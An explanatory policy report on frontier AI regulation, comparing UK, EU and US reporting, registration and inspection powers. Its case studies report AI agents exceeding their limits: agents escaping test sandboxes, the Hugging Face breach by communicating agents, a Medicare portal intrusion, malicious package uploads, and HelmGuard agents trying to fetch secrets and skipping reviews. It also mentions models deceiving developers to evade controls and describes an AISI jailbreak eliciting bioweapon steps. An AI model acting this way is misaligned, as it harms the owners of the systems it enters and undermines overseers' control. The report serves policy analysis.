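# Regulatory powers and public-private cooperation for governing powerful AI systems

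## Why governments seek binding powers over AI developers

Frontier AI regulation is the body of enacted and proposed law under which public authorities oversee the companies that build the most capable AI models. Frontier AI means general-purpose models that match or exceed the best now available, and a company that trains them is a frontier developer. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025), a paper for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, puts the number of frontier developers in the United States at five to ten.

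A frontier developer trains a model on a very large collection of text, code and other data, shapes its behaviour with further training and tests it. Staff may then use the model on the company's own code and research (internal deployment) before the company sells access to it or publishes its parameters so that anyone can download and run it (an open-weight model).

A company developing an AI model learns things that outsiders cannot observe. Its staff know how much computing power a training run used, what the model did in tests for dangerous abilities, which safeguards failed, who can access the stored parameters, and what an unreleased model is doing on the company's machines. A government sees what the company publishes or volunteers and what its own experts can find by using the finished product. Ball and Ramakrishnan expect the public to keep relying on developers for much of this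 knowledge, even under strong regulation and with far more independent testers than exist now.

Some governments have set up bodies to narrow the gap. The best known is Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), founded in 2023, which tests models with the developers' consent. AISI is an evaluator, so it can examine a model and report what it finds, but it cannot compel the developer to act. A regulator is a public authority that can set or apply binding rules and enforce them. The difference matters most when the evaluator and the developer disagree. Suppose AISI's testers conclude that a model gives a novice real help with a biological weapon, but the developer thinks its safeguards are good enough. The testers can tell the company and warn ministers, but the company can still release the model. A regulator with the right powers could order the company to delay the release.

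UK regulators cannot test AI systems before release or prevent a release, according to the Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks*. Two months later, the cross-party Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee wrote in *Guardrails for growth* (2026) that the AI Security Institute (AISI) "is not a regulator". It added that, under a voluntary system, a developer can still withhold a new model from testers until launch, keep quiet about an incident, or change nothing when officials disagree with its own assessment. The American position was similar in June 2026, when Democratic congresswoman Lori Trahan said in a statement carried by Capitol Releases that no federal agency had clear authority to step in to prevent a catastrophe.

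### The argument in four premises

The case for giving an authority statutory powers, which it can use whether or not the company agrees, needs four premises:

1. The harm from a frontier model may fall on people outside the company and its customers.
2. The developer holds most of the evidence about that harm.
3. Commercial incentives do not make developers cautious enough.
4. A public authority with legal powers can improve the outcome.

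All four have to hold, because the first three only describe a market failure, and a government might not do any better.

One argument for binding powers is that AI, like pollution, can harm people who never agreed to its use, such as a patient whose hospital loses its computers in a cyberattack carried out with a model's help. Sceptics answer that the severe versions of this harm are conjecture. *AI safety*, a House of Commons Library briefing (Rough, 2026), records continuing disagreement about what the risks are, how likely they are and how best to reduce them. The probabilities people cite are personal judgments rather than measurements. Dario Amodei, the head of the developer Anthropic, has put the chance that AI's future goes "really, really badly" at one in four, according to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026).

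The objection has lost some ground in 2026, as AI agents have escaped from test environments and broken into outside systems, though none of these incidents came near a catastrophe. The better reply is to concede the uncertainty and consider what follows from it. Ball and Ramakrishnan say that reducing it is arguably the main task of frontier regulation for now. This is a good reason to give governments powers to obtain information and test models, but a much weaker reason to let them forbid models.

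Hardly anyone disputes that developers hold the evidence, but people disagree about whether governments should use a law to obtain it. Companies already cooperate with AISI, and in September 2026 the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Google, Meta and the chipmaker Nvidia signed an accord with President Trump which, AP reported, is voluntary and relies on internal and external auditors. Ball and Ramakrishnan warn that a law could make matters worse if its duties begin when a company discovers a dangerous property in its model, because the company would then have a reason not to look. A law can avoid this problem by requiring every large developer to test and report at regular intervals, whatever it finds. Under voluntary disclosure, by contrast, a company has the least reason to share the findings that would harm it most.

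Developers have commercial reasons to avoid releasing dangerous products, which bring lawsuits and drive customers away, but these reasons have limits. Developers told the MPs that they would not release unsafe models, and Anthropic kept its Mythos model from general release after it proved able to find thousands of vulnerabilities in major operating systems and browsers. However, lawsuits come after the harm, and a company can pay no more in damages than it owns, so the threat of liability is weakest, relative to the harm, for the largest possible losses. Competition also discourages caution, because a developer that delays a release can lose customers to one that does not.

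Leaders of AI developers have themselves come close to conceding the case for binding powers. In September 2026 Amodei published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which Elon Musk of xAI and Sam Altman of OpenAI backed, according to LBC's *UK 'ill-equipped' to prevent 'serious human rights threats' of AI* (2026). Calling for everyone to slow down may also suit whichever company is ahead. The evidence given to MPs is harder to dismiss. Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill* summarises evidence that companies apply different safety thresholds and judge for themselves whether their systems meet them. Former employees also described commercial pressure, restrictive contracts and financial reasons to keep quiet. They had left over safety concerns, so they are not a random sample of staff. Even so, the Mythos decision was Anthropic's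 to make, and another company could have decided differently.

The claim that a public authority would improve things is the most doubtful of the four. Governments have too few people who understand the technology, and they write rules more slowly than developers change their models. They may also protect the wrong firms. OpenAI now supports mandatory safety requirements for the biggest developers, and TechRadar's *Nowhere in the world, including the UK* (2026) raises the concern that rich companies can absorb the cost of compulsory testing far more easily than challengers can. Regulation might also slow growth. In a House of Lords debate in June 2026, one peer attributed the government's hesitation to its fear of impeding growth and to the example of Europe, where, in the peer's view, regulation had damaged innovation (Parallel Parliament, 2026). A government could also use these powers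 against a company for political reasons.

AISI partly answers the charge of government incompetence, since it shows that a state can recruit people whom developers take seriously. High thresholds partly address the worry about small firms. Each power is probably best judged separately, because an authority needs only modest skill to receive an incident report and act on it, but far more to judge whether a training run is safe.

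### From a proposal of 2023 to the laws of 2026

Much of this programme goes back to Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023), in *Frontier AI Regulation*, a white paper whose contributors included staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft as well as academics. They gave three reasons for treating frontier models differently from other software. Dangerous capabilities can appear unexpectedly, and testers may miss them. A developer cannot reliably prevent misuse of a model once many people have access to it. And capabilities spread, by theft, imitation or open release, to people who will not keep the safeguards. Anderljung and colleagues welcomed self-regulation as a first step and thought it unlikely to suffice. They proposed three building blocks:

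- a process for setting safety standards and revising them quickly;
- registration and reporting, so that regulators can see what developers are doing;
- a means of securing compliance, either through an authority that can punish breaches or through licensing, under which a developer may not deploy, or perhaps even train, a model without approval.

Four legal texts show how far legislators have gone since then.

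The EU AI Act has been in force since August 2024. Most of it concerns uses of AI, such as hiring, and its duties for high-risk uses start later. A separate chapter covers general-purpose models. Since August 2025, developers of the most powerful of these models have had to assess and reduce severe risks and report serious incidents. The European Commission's powers to enforce those duties date from August 2026.

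California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework explaining how they assess and limit severe risks. It also requires all frontier developers to report critical safety incidents to the state.

The FRONTIER Act, a bill in the US Congress, combines published frameworks, incident reports and audits with emergency orders to suspend a model. Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Trahan introduced it on 23 July 2026, and LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists its referral to two House committees. As introduced, it would also preempt, or override, state laws that impose their own duties in the same areas, including SB 53. On 19 November Trahan released a summary of a revised version that would let stronger state laws survive, but the full text was still unavailable ten days later, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA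 Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). If the bill doesn't pass before this Congress ends in early January, it will lapse, and its sponsors would have to reintroduce it in a Congress where Democrats will hold both chambers, as Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*.

The UK Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would extend existing cybersecurity duties to data centres and to firms that run other organisations' IT. It is not a frontier AI law, though it may cover some of the companies that such a law would. The business committee still described the bill's protections as proposals in its 14 October announcement, *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026).

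Of the measures proposed in the white paper, reporting has made the most progress. Standards have been adopted in a weaker form, since under SB 53 each developer writes its own framework. Europe and California can both fine developers that break the rules. None of the four texts includes licensing of developers.

### Who decides what risk is acceptable

Laws of this kind claim to serve the public interest, meaning the interest of everyone a decision affects, whether or not they buy the product or own shares in the company. That interest includes AI's benefits as well as protection from its harms. Using OECD productivity estimates, the business committee calculated that AI could make the British economy up to £400 billion larger after ten years, so needless delay also harms the public. No useful model is free of risk, and the people who gain from it may not be those it would hurt. Testing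 can help estimate how likely a harm is, but someone still has to decide how much risk to accept in exchange for cheaper medicine or faster growth, and the developer makes that decision if the law does not.

Under the July version of the FRONTIER Act, a developer's precautions are acceptable if they ensure that the model's "anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk", according to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary*. The bill defines catastrophic risk, roughly, as a foreseeable and material risk that the model contributes to at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident involving weapons, an autonomous crime or a loss of control. An independent verification organisation (IVO), a private body with a government licence, would apply this test to the very largest developers. Each developer would choose and hire its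 own IVO.

Suppose a model saves 200 lives a year through better diagnosis but also carries some yearly chance of enabling an attack that kills 100,000 people. If "outweigh" means comparing expected deaths, the model passes such a test as long as that chance stays below 1 in 500, the point at which expected deaths from an attack reach 200 a year. If the model improves and saves 2,000 lives a year, the permitted chance rises to 1 in 50. A fixed ceiling, say 1 in a million for any attack on that scale, would rule out both of those risks. An assessor could also read "outweigh" more strictly and count a catastrophe as worse than the same number of deaths spread over many accidents. The summary prescribes no method, so unless later rules supply one, the outcome depends on weights that a private body picks.

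The business committee began by asking who should decide what risks society accepts. It proposed that ministers, who answer to Parliament, make that decision, with AISI supplying the technical evidence and a separate regulator enforcing the result. According to Society for Computers & Law, the MPs also want companies and citizens to be able to find out who set a limit, what evidence supported it and how to contest it. The MPs do not propose a limit themselves, and the first gap they list is the lack of definitions of harm and risk.

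The two approaches overlap. A vote of Congress on a criterion is a democratic decision, and British ministers would need some criterion to reach a decision. But the American bill leaves the hardest part of the judgment, how much weight to give a small chance of mass death, to the organisation furthest from the voters. The committee's version is better on that point, though its risk limits would change with the politics of the day. Trahan's revision may yet change the American test.

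### Models or companies

A law on frontier AI also needs a criterion for whom it covers. Anderljung and colleagues admitted that their definition of a frontier model, one that *could* have dangerous capabilities, was too imprecise for a statute. As a first approximation, they suggested looking at models trained with a very large amount of computation. Legislators adopted this idea as the compute threshold. The usual American figure is 10^26 operations. It would take 10,000 chips, each running at a full speed of 10^15 operations a second, about 116 days to perform that many. The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 operations.

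The threshold is attractive because a developer can estimate the number before training starts, when nobody knows what the model will be able to do. But Ball and Ramakrishnan think it is a poor guide to a model's abilities. Their main example is OpenAI's o1, released in September 2024. Its advantage in mathematics and coding came from reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) and extra computation while answering, rather than from a much larger training run. A small version, o1-mini, beat many frontier models at coding and almost certainly fell below the 10^26 threshold.

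The computation used to train a model is also hard to count. States could disagree about whether to include the computation that produced artificial training data, a failed run that engineers restarted from an earlier point, or learning that continues after release. A company could also arrange its accounting to stay just under the threshold. As computing gets cheaper, a fixed threshold gradually covers ordinary models that nobody meant to regulate.

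One objection to regulating the uses of AI instead of its developers is that users can't fix some of the problems. If a model deceives the people who use it, it acquired that tendency in training, and a bank or school that buys access can do little about it. Rules on use may also be too broad. A failed Texas bill, HB 1709, would have required impact assessments for any AI decision with a material effect on access to jobs or services. On one reading, it might have covered a small business that advertised a vacancy on social media.

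One proposal is to regulate the companies that develop AI instead of individual models. The rules might apply, for example, to any company that spends more than $1 billion in a calendar year on research and development of general-purpose AI. Regulators approve drugs one at a time because a drug does not usually become more dangerous after it leaves the factory, but they supervise the whole bank because a failure inside it can make a safe financial product risky overnight. Several frontier AI risks resemble the bank's because they don't come from any single model. A spy may steal a training method, an employee may sabotage a safety system, or hundreds of small models working together may do what no single one could. A company-based law also avoids having to define when an altered model becomes a new one, because the company can report at fixed intervals on everything it is building.

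Companies might try to split themselves up to stay under the spending threshold. Ball and Ramakrishnan are not very worried about this, because banking and labour law already have ways of treating linked firms as one, and evasion would be conspicuous with so few firms at the frontier. The harder objection is that dangerous capabilities may spread to developers who spend far less. Ball and Ramakrishnan write that they "do not have any very good answer" to how those developers should be regulated. The problem looks more pressing now than it did in 2025, as the business committee describes Chinese open-weight models as easy to adopt and difficult to control once released.

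The FRONTIER Act mixes the two triggers. A company enters its scope by training a model with more than 10^26 operations. Heavier duties depend on money, measured together with affiliates over the preceding 36 months:

| Tier in the July 2026 bill | Trigger | Examples of duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | has trained, or begun to train, a model above 10^26 operations | report on each new model; report critical incidents |
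| Large | also revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion of AI development spending | published safety framework; yearly audit |
| Very large | also revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion of such spending | continuing assessment by an IVO |

This spares small firms the expensive duties and covers conduct inside the larger companies, but it keeps one of the weaknesses of compute thresholds. According to the summary, the responsible official can raise the thresholds by rule, and so could exempt ordinary models as computing gets cheaper. The summary mentions no power to lower the thresholds, so the official could not bring in a dangerous model that needed fewer than 10^26 operations.

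A rival bill, the AI Kill Switch Act, would apparently not have covered the incident that prompted it because of how its trigger is worded. Its sponsors introduced it two days after OpenAI disclosed that one of its agents had breached the AI platform Hugging Face. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), that breach began in an internal test with an unreleased model. The bill excludes incidents in structured testing and covers only systems that cost more than $100 million in computing to train and that an operator offers to others, with at least $500 million of revenue from the system in the previous year.

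### The ten gaps

The business committee's November 2026 report is the most complete recent list of what a government lacks without a frontier AI law. The MPs want an AI Safety and Security Bill in the next parliamentary session and a new regulator separate from AISI. The right-hand column of the table below gives the power or duty that would close each gap, mostly taken from the committee's recommendations.

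| Gap in UK law | What would close it |
|---|---|
| 1. No definition of unacceptable harms or risk thresholds | limits that ministers set on AISI's evidence |
| 2. No statutory power to access models | a legal right to examine a model |
| 3. No independent verification of safety claims | a power to make developers submit to outside checks |
| 4. Weak controls on training, testing, internal deployment and containment | duties that apply during development; a power to pause high-risk training |
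| 5. No mandatory safety assessment before deployment | evidence, open to independent scrutiny, before release |
| 6. No mandatory incident reporting | a duty to report incidents and near misses |
| 7. No power to restrict or halt | orders to delay, prohibit or suspend |
| 8. Weak safeguards for irreversible release | stricter conditions before a developer publishes a model's parameters |
| 9. Inadequate liability and redress | clear responsibility along the supply chain; routes to compensation |
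| 10. Weak protection for whistleblowers | protected channels for employees |

The items differ considerably in what the state needs to carry them out. Incident reports and whistleblower channels mostly require a competent office to receive them and a law that penalizes failure to report. A power to halt training requires officials who can tell a dangerous run from a harmless one, possibly within days, and who can defend the decision in court. It also depends on the first item, a stated limit, because without one there is no agreed standard by which the regulator can justify an order or the developer can contest it.

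## Powers to obtain information from developers

According to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*, the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, spoke to Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind on 28 November 2026 and pressed both on what they were seeing in their own research. Few officials can get such a conversation, and neither man had to answer. A civil servant who wants the results of a particular test needs a law that requires the company to hand them over. Civil servants often don't know that a test took place, so the law also has to require companies to report some things without being asked.

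Legislators have five main instruments for obtaining information from developers. Public disclosure requires a developer to publish information. Registration puts its name, contacts and owners on an official file. Periodic confidential reports go to officials at fixed intervals, while incident reports follow particular events. A formal information request is a binding question from an authority to a company it chooses. The table below shows how California's SB 53, the July version of the federal FRONTIER Act and the EU AI Act use these instruments. It draws on National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026), the text of the federal bill published by the Office of Rep. Trahan, and a law firm's account at Mondaq.

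| Instrument | Who must report, and to whom | When | If the answer is false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public disclosure (SB 53, FRONTIER Act) | all frontier developers, to the public, on each new model; large ones also publish a safety framework | at or before release; yearly review of the framework | California: civil penalty for large developers. Federal bill: civil penalty if the developer knew |
| Registration (FRONTIER Act) | large developers, to the Commerce Department | yearly, and when ownership or other details change | $10,000 a day |
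| Periodic confidential report (SB 53, FRONTIER Act) | large developers, to California's Office of Emergency Services or the Commerce Department | every three months by default | California: civil penalty. Federal bill: general law against lying to officials |
| Incident report (SB 53, FRONTIER Act) | all frontier developers, to the same two offices | California: 15 days. Federal bill: 72 hours. Both: 24 hours if life is at imminent risk | as for periodic reports |
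| Formal information request (EU AI Act) | any provider of general-purpose models that the European Commission picks | by the deadline in the request | fine |

### Public reports and registers

A model report under the FRONTIER Act would give the release date, the intended uses, any restrictions, every catastrophic risk assessment and its results, and how much outsiders were involved. SB 53 calls for a similar report. Readers can compare what a company promised in its safety framework with what it did for a given model. But the developer designs the tests and writes up the results, and the FRONTIER Act would let it redact trade secrets, cybersecurity details and its methods of preventing risk. The developer would have to describe and justify each redaction, keep the redacted text for five years and send the full version to the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, who would run the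 scheme.

The bill bans developers from making statements in these model reports that they know to be inaccurate or misleading, but it excuses statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. A company that tested its model badly but honestly believed the results would probably not violate the ban. The bill's reporting section has no equivalent ban for incident reports or quarterly summaries, though a general federal statute already makes it a crime to knowingly lie to a federal agency about a material fact.

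Unlike SB 53, which has no register, the federal bill would bar a large frontier developer from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model unless it had filed a current disclosure statement and paid a fee. The statement would list the company's names, offices, three contacts and owners. A privately held company would name everyone who holds 5% or more, or who held that much in the previous five years. A listed company would name only holders of 50% or more, and often there are none. This difference matters less than it seems to, because American securities law already requires anyone who acquires more than 5% of a listed company's voting shares to disclose it. According to Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 also require large developers to keep ownership and business details on file with the state. The Illinois bill was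 still awaiting the governor's signature at the time.

Companies may not operate without filing a statement, but this differs from licensing because the registration provisions give no ground for turning a company away. The Under Secretary receives the statements and publishes a list of the companies that have filed, so officials mostly gain knowledge of whom to ask for information. The penalty of $10,000 a day, or $3.65 million a year, is small compared with the $1 billion or more that a large developer has spent on AI development in three years.

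### Quarterly summaries and incident reports

Internal deployment is harder for outsiders to observe than anything else a developer does, since nothing has gone on sale. SB 53 therefore requires large frontier developers (those with revenue above $500 million in the previous year) to assess the catastrophic risks from their own use of their models and send summaries to the Office of Emergency Services. Summaries are due every three months unless the developer specifies another reasonable schedule in writing. The FRONTIER Act has almost the same rule, except that the Under Secretary would have to agree to the other schedule. Officials may learn from a summary that the company considers a risk low, and perhaps why, without seeing the evidence behind that view, such as logs or test results.

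All frontier developers, large or not, must report critical safety incidents to the California office within 15 days of discovery. Where an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, they have 24 hours. National Law Review describes four kinds of incident:

- unauthorised access to a model's stored parameters;
- loss of control that results in death or bodily injury;
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about;
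- a model's use of deceptive techniques against its own developer to get round safety controls.

The penalties, up to $1 million for each violation, apply only to large developers. Smaller frontier companies must report incidents but do not face these penalties if they fail to do so.

The FRONTIER Act would cut the 15-day reporting deadline to 72 hours. The 72 hours would start when a developer learns enough to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred, so it could not wait until its investigators were certain. If there were imminent danger to life, the developer would have 24 hours to tell a law enforcement agency. The same two sponsors released a discussion draft in June that still had California's 15 days. By then, New York and Illinois had chosen 72 hours, with penalties of up to $3 million for repeat violations, as Future of Privacy Forum notes.

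Within three days, a developer can often establish that something happened but can seldom find out why. The federal bill allows for this by requiring little at first: the date, the reason the event qualifies, whether it involved internal use, and whatever else the Under Secretary's rules add. The developer could amend the report later. A fifteen-day deadline leaves time for a proper investigation, but in the meantime other companies may have the same fault without knowing it.

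### The European Commission's first requests

A formal request lets an authority ask for information that a developer may have left out of even an honest incident report. Article 91 of the EU AI Act has let the Commission make such requests to providers of general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. Each request must state its legal basis, its purpose, the information required, the deadline, and the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers.

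The AI Office, the Commission body that oversees these models, sent its first requests on 29 August. One set, on safety, covered the models' security, their evaluation by independent outsiders, and how companies monitor them once they are on the market. The Commission has not named the recipients, but its executive vice-president for technology, Henna Virkkunen, reportedly confirmed that they included developers of some of the world's most advanced models. The other set went to more than 30 companies that had neither published a detailed summary of their training data nor taken part in informal compliance talks. These companies must supply the summaries and explain how they comply with copyright law.

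Mondaq reports no answers, findings or fines from either set, so it is too early to judge what the requests have achieved. For the copyright questions, the AI Office tried conversation first and then used compulsion on the companies that stayed away, which is where a binding power adds most to a voluntary system. The office can also get leads from businesses that build products on someone else's model. These businesses can lodge complaints under Article 89, and a well-supported complaint can give the office grounds for a request. If the answers are inadequate, the office can evaluate the model itself under Article 92, though how many answers it can check depends on its staff.

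### What the British AI clause permits

The UK Cyber Security and Resilience Bill had not become law at the start of December 2026. ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns* called it "upcoming" on 1 December, and IBTimes UK's *DWP Cyber Attack Raises AI Threat Fears* reported that the government planned to pass it. The bill would require organisations, mainly those that suffer serious attacks, to report them within 24 hours. A frontier developer would not have to report an attack just because its model carried it out.

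In February the Conservative spokesman Ben Spencer moved an amendment that would have required incident reports to state whether a new kind of failure in a machine-learning system was involved, even if the damage had been prevented (TheyWorkForYou, *Clause 15*, 2026). On 12 October the government announced that it would look at how organisations could identify and report near misses, according to HSF Kramer's *Cyber Monthly Wrap-up (UK, EMEA And The US)* (2026). Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* reports that a week later the government tabled an amendment meant to help it learn how AI security incidents occur and prevent repeats, with secondary legislation and consultation to follow.

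Commentators disagree about what the new clause allows. Miller, in *Cyber security*, describes a power to gather information when a "loss of oversight or control" of an AI agent causes an incident. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, describes a much larger power, backed by sanctions, with broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, test their platforms and make them test their models. On Smith's account, foreign developers come into scope because a developer could count as a critical supplier to an energy company or data centre that uses its model.

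The accounts conflict less than they seem to, because Miller is mainly concerned with what triggers the power and Smith with which companies it could reach. A British authority might be able to question a Californian developer after an incident at a British power company without having a general right to inspect that developer. Telecompaper reports that the purpose is to understand incidents in order to prevent more of them, which fits this narrower power better. Smith was also writing before the main Lords debate on the clause, and Miller after MPs had discussed it. It therefore seems reasonably safe to say that the clause covers gathering information after an incident with an AI agent. It could also be read as allowing compulsory testing of foreign models, but that reading has less support, and much will depend on the secondary legislation. When the MP Chi Onwurah asked the minister in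 charge for an example of what the clause would capture, he had none ready and said he might have to write to her.

The bill would not require firms to report near misses. Miller, the chief technology officer of the security firm HelmGuard, describes an agent at the firm that tried to fetch secrets from its live systems. The firm's defences stopped the agent, so no incident occurred, and under the bill HelmGuard could choose whether to report the attempt. As a security firm, HelmGuard has a commercial interest in making agents sound alarming. Even so, a blocked attempt does no damage and gives officials the same warning as a successful one.

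### The Hugging Face breach under each law

The breach of Hugging Face in July 2026, which began in an internal OpenAI test, is a hard case for all these regimes. According to Mondaq's *Cyber And AI Regulation In The UK*, about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another reportedly managed to communicate through a message board. They exchanged 70,000 messages and files over several days without anyone noticing, and 700 of the agents then carried out a real cyberattack. Nobody appears to have been hurt.

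SB 53 was in force, but its definition of loss of control covers only cases that result in death or bodily injury. That definition therefore did not require a report, even though most people would call this breach a loss of control. Deception is a more promising basis for requiring one. If the agents deceived OpenAI to get around its monitoring, the company had 15 days from discovery to report it. OpenAI could argue that the agents simply found an open channel and used it, which involves no deception. If no incident report was required, the breach might still have affected the next quarterly summary on internal use, but up to three months later and only as part of a general risk assessment.

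The shorter 72-hour deadline in New York and Illinois might not have helped, because it applies only to events that meet the states' definitions. The Future of Privacy Forum contrasts those definitions with the June federal draft, which did not require actual harm such as death, injury or loss of property.

If the FRONTIER Act had been law, it would very probably have required OpenAI to report the incident, because it lists loss of control of a frontier model as a critical safety incident even when no one is injured. The report would have been due 72 hours after OpenAI's engineers realised what was going on. The 24-hour rule would have applied only if there was a danger to life. Hugging Face could have used the same confidential channel, which the bill opens to members of the public, although the Under Secretary would not have had to read its report. However, the bill's list of definitions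 does not include "loss of control", so a company might argue that it never lost control of agents that its staff could still have switched off.

In Europe, Article 55 of the AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents promptly, according to TechRadar's *Why kill switches won’t contain AI incidents*. An attack on an outside company could well be serious enough. But the Act mainly covers models that companies place on the European market, so OpenAI could have disputed whether its duties extended to an internal test of an unreleased model. The British clause, which refers to loss of oversight or control, comes closest to describing what happened. It would have let officials ask questions once they knew of an incident, but it would have been less useful for discovering one.

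So no American law then in force clearly required OpenAI to tell a government about the breach. OpenAI did disclose it, and the news led Anthropic to examine its own agents, where it found comparable incidents. A misconfiguration had left supposedly isolated test environments connected to the internet, and models that had been told they were in a simulation reached live systems. OpenAI's disclosure had exposed a fault at another company, a benefit that the disclosing company has little commercial reason to consider.

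### Three months without notice

Late disclosure can delay a government's response to a breach. In June 2026, an OpenAI agent breached an Australian Medicare data portal, but the government learned of it only in September, according to *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, 2026). The prime minister described the direct effects as minor. Until September, however, Australian officials had no notice from OpenAI that would have prompted them to check what the agent had reached or fix the weakness it had used. If the agent had copied patients' records, those patients would not have been warned until September either.

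The delay also meant that related incidents were not considered together. According to TechRadar, researchers have attributed more than 2,000 malicious packages, uploaded to the software registry RubyGems in May, to a swarm of OpenAI agents. The Medicare breach followed in June and the Hugging Face breach in July. An office that had heard about the first two incidents by early July might have asked OpenAI how it was containing its agents, perhaps in time to help prevent the third. If the company discovered the Medicare breach in June, a 72-hour rule would have required a report by 3 July at the latest, and a 15-day rule by mid-July. A quarterly reporting rule could have allowed a delay as long as the actual one.

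These deadlines might not have helped Australia. Reports under SB 53 go to a Californian office, and reports under the FRONTIER Act go to a federal one. The federal bill's incident provisions do not require a developer to notify the owner of a system its agent has entered, or the owner's government. When a company's agents can reach any computer on the internet, a duty to notify the victim seems at least as important as a duty to notify the home regulator.

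### Employees as a check on company reports

Officials usually cannot tell what a company's report leaves out, but some of the company's employees can. SB 53 forbids frontier developers to retaliate against "covered employees" who disclose catastrophic risks or breaches of the Act. Developers must set up an internal channel for these disclosures and tell covered employees their rights, through either a permanent workplace notice or a yearly written one. An employee who suffers retaliation can sue and ask the court for a quick order to stop it. Only the state's attorney general, not private citizens, can sue to enforce the Act's reporting duties.

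The weakness of the Act's protections is that they cover only employees who are responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. This includes someone who runs dangerous-capability tests but may exclude a network engineer who notices a thousand agents posting to a message board, even though that engineer could be the most important witness. The June federal draft would have protected employees of AI companies more generally, but only for reporting violations of federal AI law. It would not have protected someone who warned of a serious danger that broke no rule, whereas California's Act would protect a covered employee who did so. A better law would protect the wider group of employees in the federal draft and the wider range of reports in California's Act.

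Whistleblower protection probably has most of its effect by deterring people from hiding problems, even when nobody reports anything. A manager tempted to leave an awkward result out of a quarterly summary has to consider how many colleagues know about it and what they could safely do. Former employees told British MPs that contracts and unvested shares keep people quiet, which would weaken this deterrent. It also depends on someone noticing the problem, and in one case nobody noticed 70,000 messages for several days.

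### Overload, secrecy and the incentive not to look

Critics of compulsory reporting worry that officials will receive more than they can read. This is unlikely with scheduled reports, because even if all of the five to ten frontier developers in the United States counted as large, they would submit at most 40 quarterly summaries a year. The number of incident reports is harder to predict. HelmGuard found its agents changing colleagues' code, skipping required reviews and bringing in outside software without approval, and a law requiring a separate report of each such event would produce more reports than any office could handle. The FRONTIER Act limits how many reports officials must read by applying the duty to report only to frontier developers and four kinds of incident, and by requiring the Under Secretary to review developers' reports but not those from the public. For near misses,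 a sensible compromise might be to require an individual report whenever an agent gets past a barrier meant to contain it, and quarterly totals for lesser misbehaviour.

Trade secrets are a more serious concern, because the most useful reports are also the most valuable to a thief. A competitor could learn how a safeguard works from a full account of its failure, and an attacker could learn how to defeat it. Confidential reporting keeps the account from competitors but protects less well against attackers, since governments get hacked too. IBTimes UK reported that Britain's Department for Work and Pensions suffered a cyberattack in late November 2026, and that investigators were still trying to establish whether the attackers had accessed or removed information. The FRONTIER Act requires the Under Secretary to restrict incident reports and internal-use summaries to staff with a specific need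 to know. It also lets the attorney general of any state opt in to receive them, which could put copies in dozens of other offices. The bill allows a developer to insist that auditors read sensitive material on its premises and take nothing away. Officials could accept the same condition for the most sensitive material and keep only a short summary on file.

The strongest objection, raised by Ball and Ramakrishnan, is that a reporting duty triggered by discovery rewards a company for discovering less. Both American reporting deadlines have this flaw. A developer with poor monitoring learns of an escape late, or never, and owes no report in the meantime. The FRONTIER Act removes part of this incentive by not counting deception that appears in a test designed to elicit it, so a company can look for deception without creating an incident each time it finds some. Quarterly summaries also help,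 as do reports from victims and employees, which a company cannot prevent by neglecting its own logs.

Officials can also ask a company how it looks for problems. The Commission did this in August when it asked developers about monitoring and outside evaluation. A company that monitors little then has to admit it or risk a fine for a misleading answer. But a company may sincerely describe a monitoring system that doesn't work, and officials who cannot test the system won't learn this from a written answer.

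## Powers to inspect and test models

A company's documents describe the tests its staff thought of and the results they recorded, but someone with access to the model can try things nobody at the company tried. The Indian Express' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* describes four experts at Britain's AISI asking a chatbot for the ingredients of a biological weapon. The chatbot refused, but after the experts used an algorithm to send it thousands of automated prompts, it eventually produced a list of materials and step-by-step instructions. A company that had tried only the plain question could have honestly reported that its model refuses such requests.

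Testing can't replace documents, because testing a finished model doesn't reveal who can copy it or which warnings managers overruled. How much inspectors learn therefore depends on how much of the company they have a right to examine.

### Levels of access

Access can range from an ordinary customer's account to everything an employee can see. In the table, "weights" are a model's trained parameters, and "activations" are the numbers it computes from them while working on a particular input.

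| Access | What an examiner can find out | What the examiner still can't tell |
|---|---|---|
| Queries only | what a user, including a determined attacker, can get the model to do | whether a refusal means that the model lacks an ability or that a filter is hiding it |
| Queries with safeguards removed | what the model can do once nothing holds it back | how well the safeguards protect the public; abilities that the tester's prompts fail to bring out |
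| Weights and activations | whether extra training brings out hidden abilities; possible internal signs of deception | what an internal pattern means, where the science is unsettled; why the model turned out as it did |
| Training records | which data and rewards shaped the model; whether the company trained it on the test questions | anything that nobody recorded; how the model will behave in new situations |
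| Interviews with staff | what worried the engineers; why managers went ahead | whatever the staff don't know or won't say |

Whether a refusal comes from the model or from a filter matters most if someone steals the weights, because the thief can run the model without the filter. But testing without safeguards shows little about the product the public will use, so a full assessment needs tests both with and without them.

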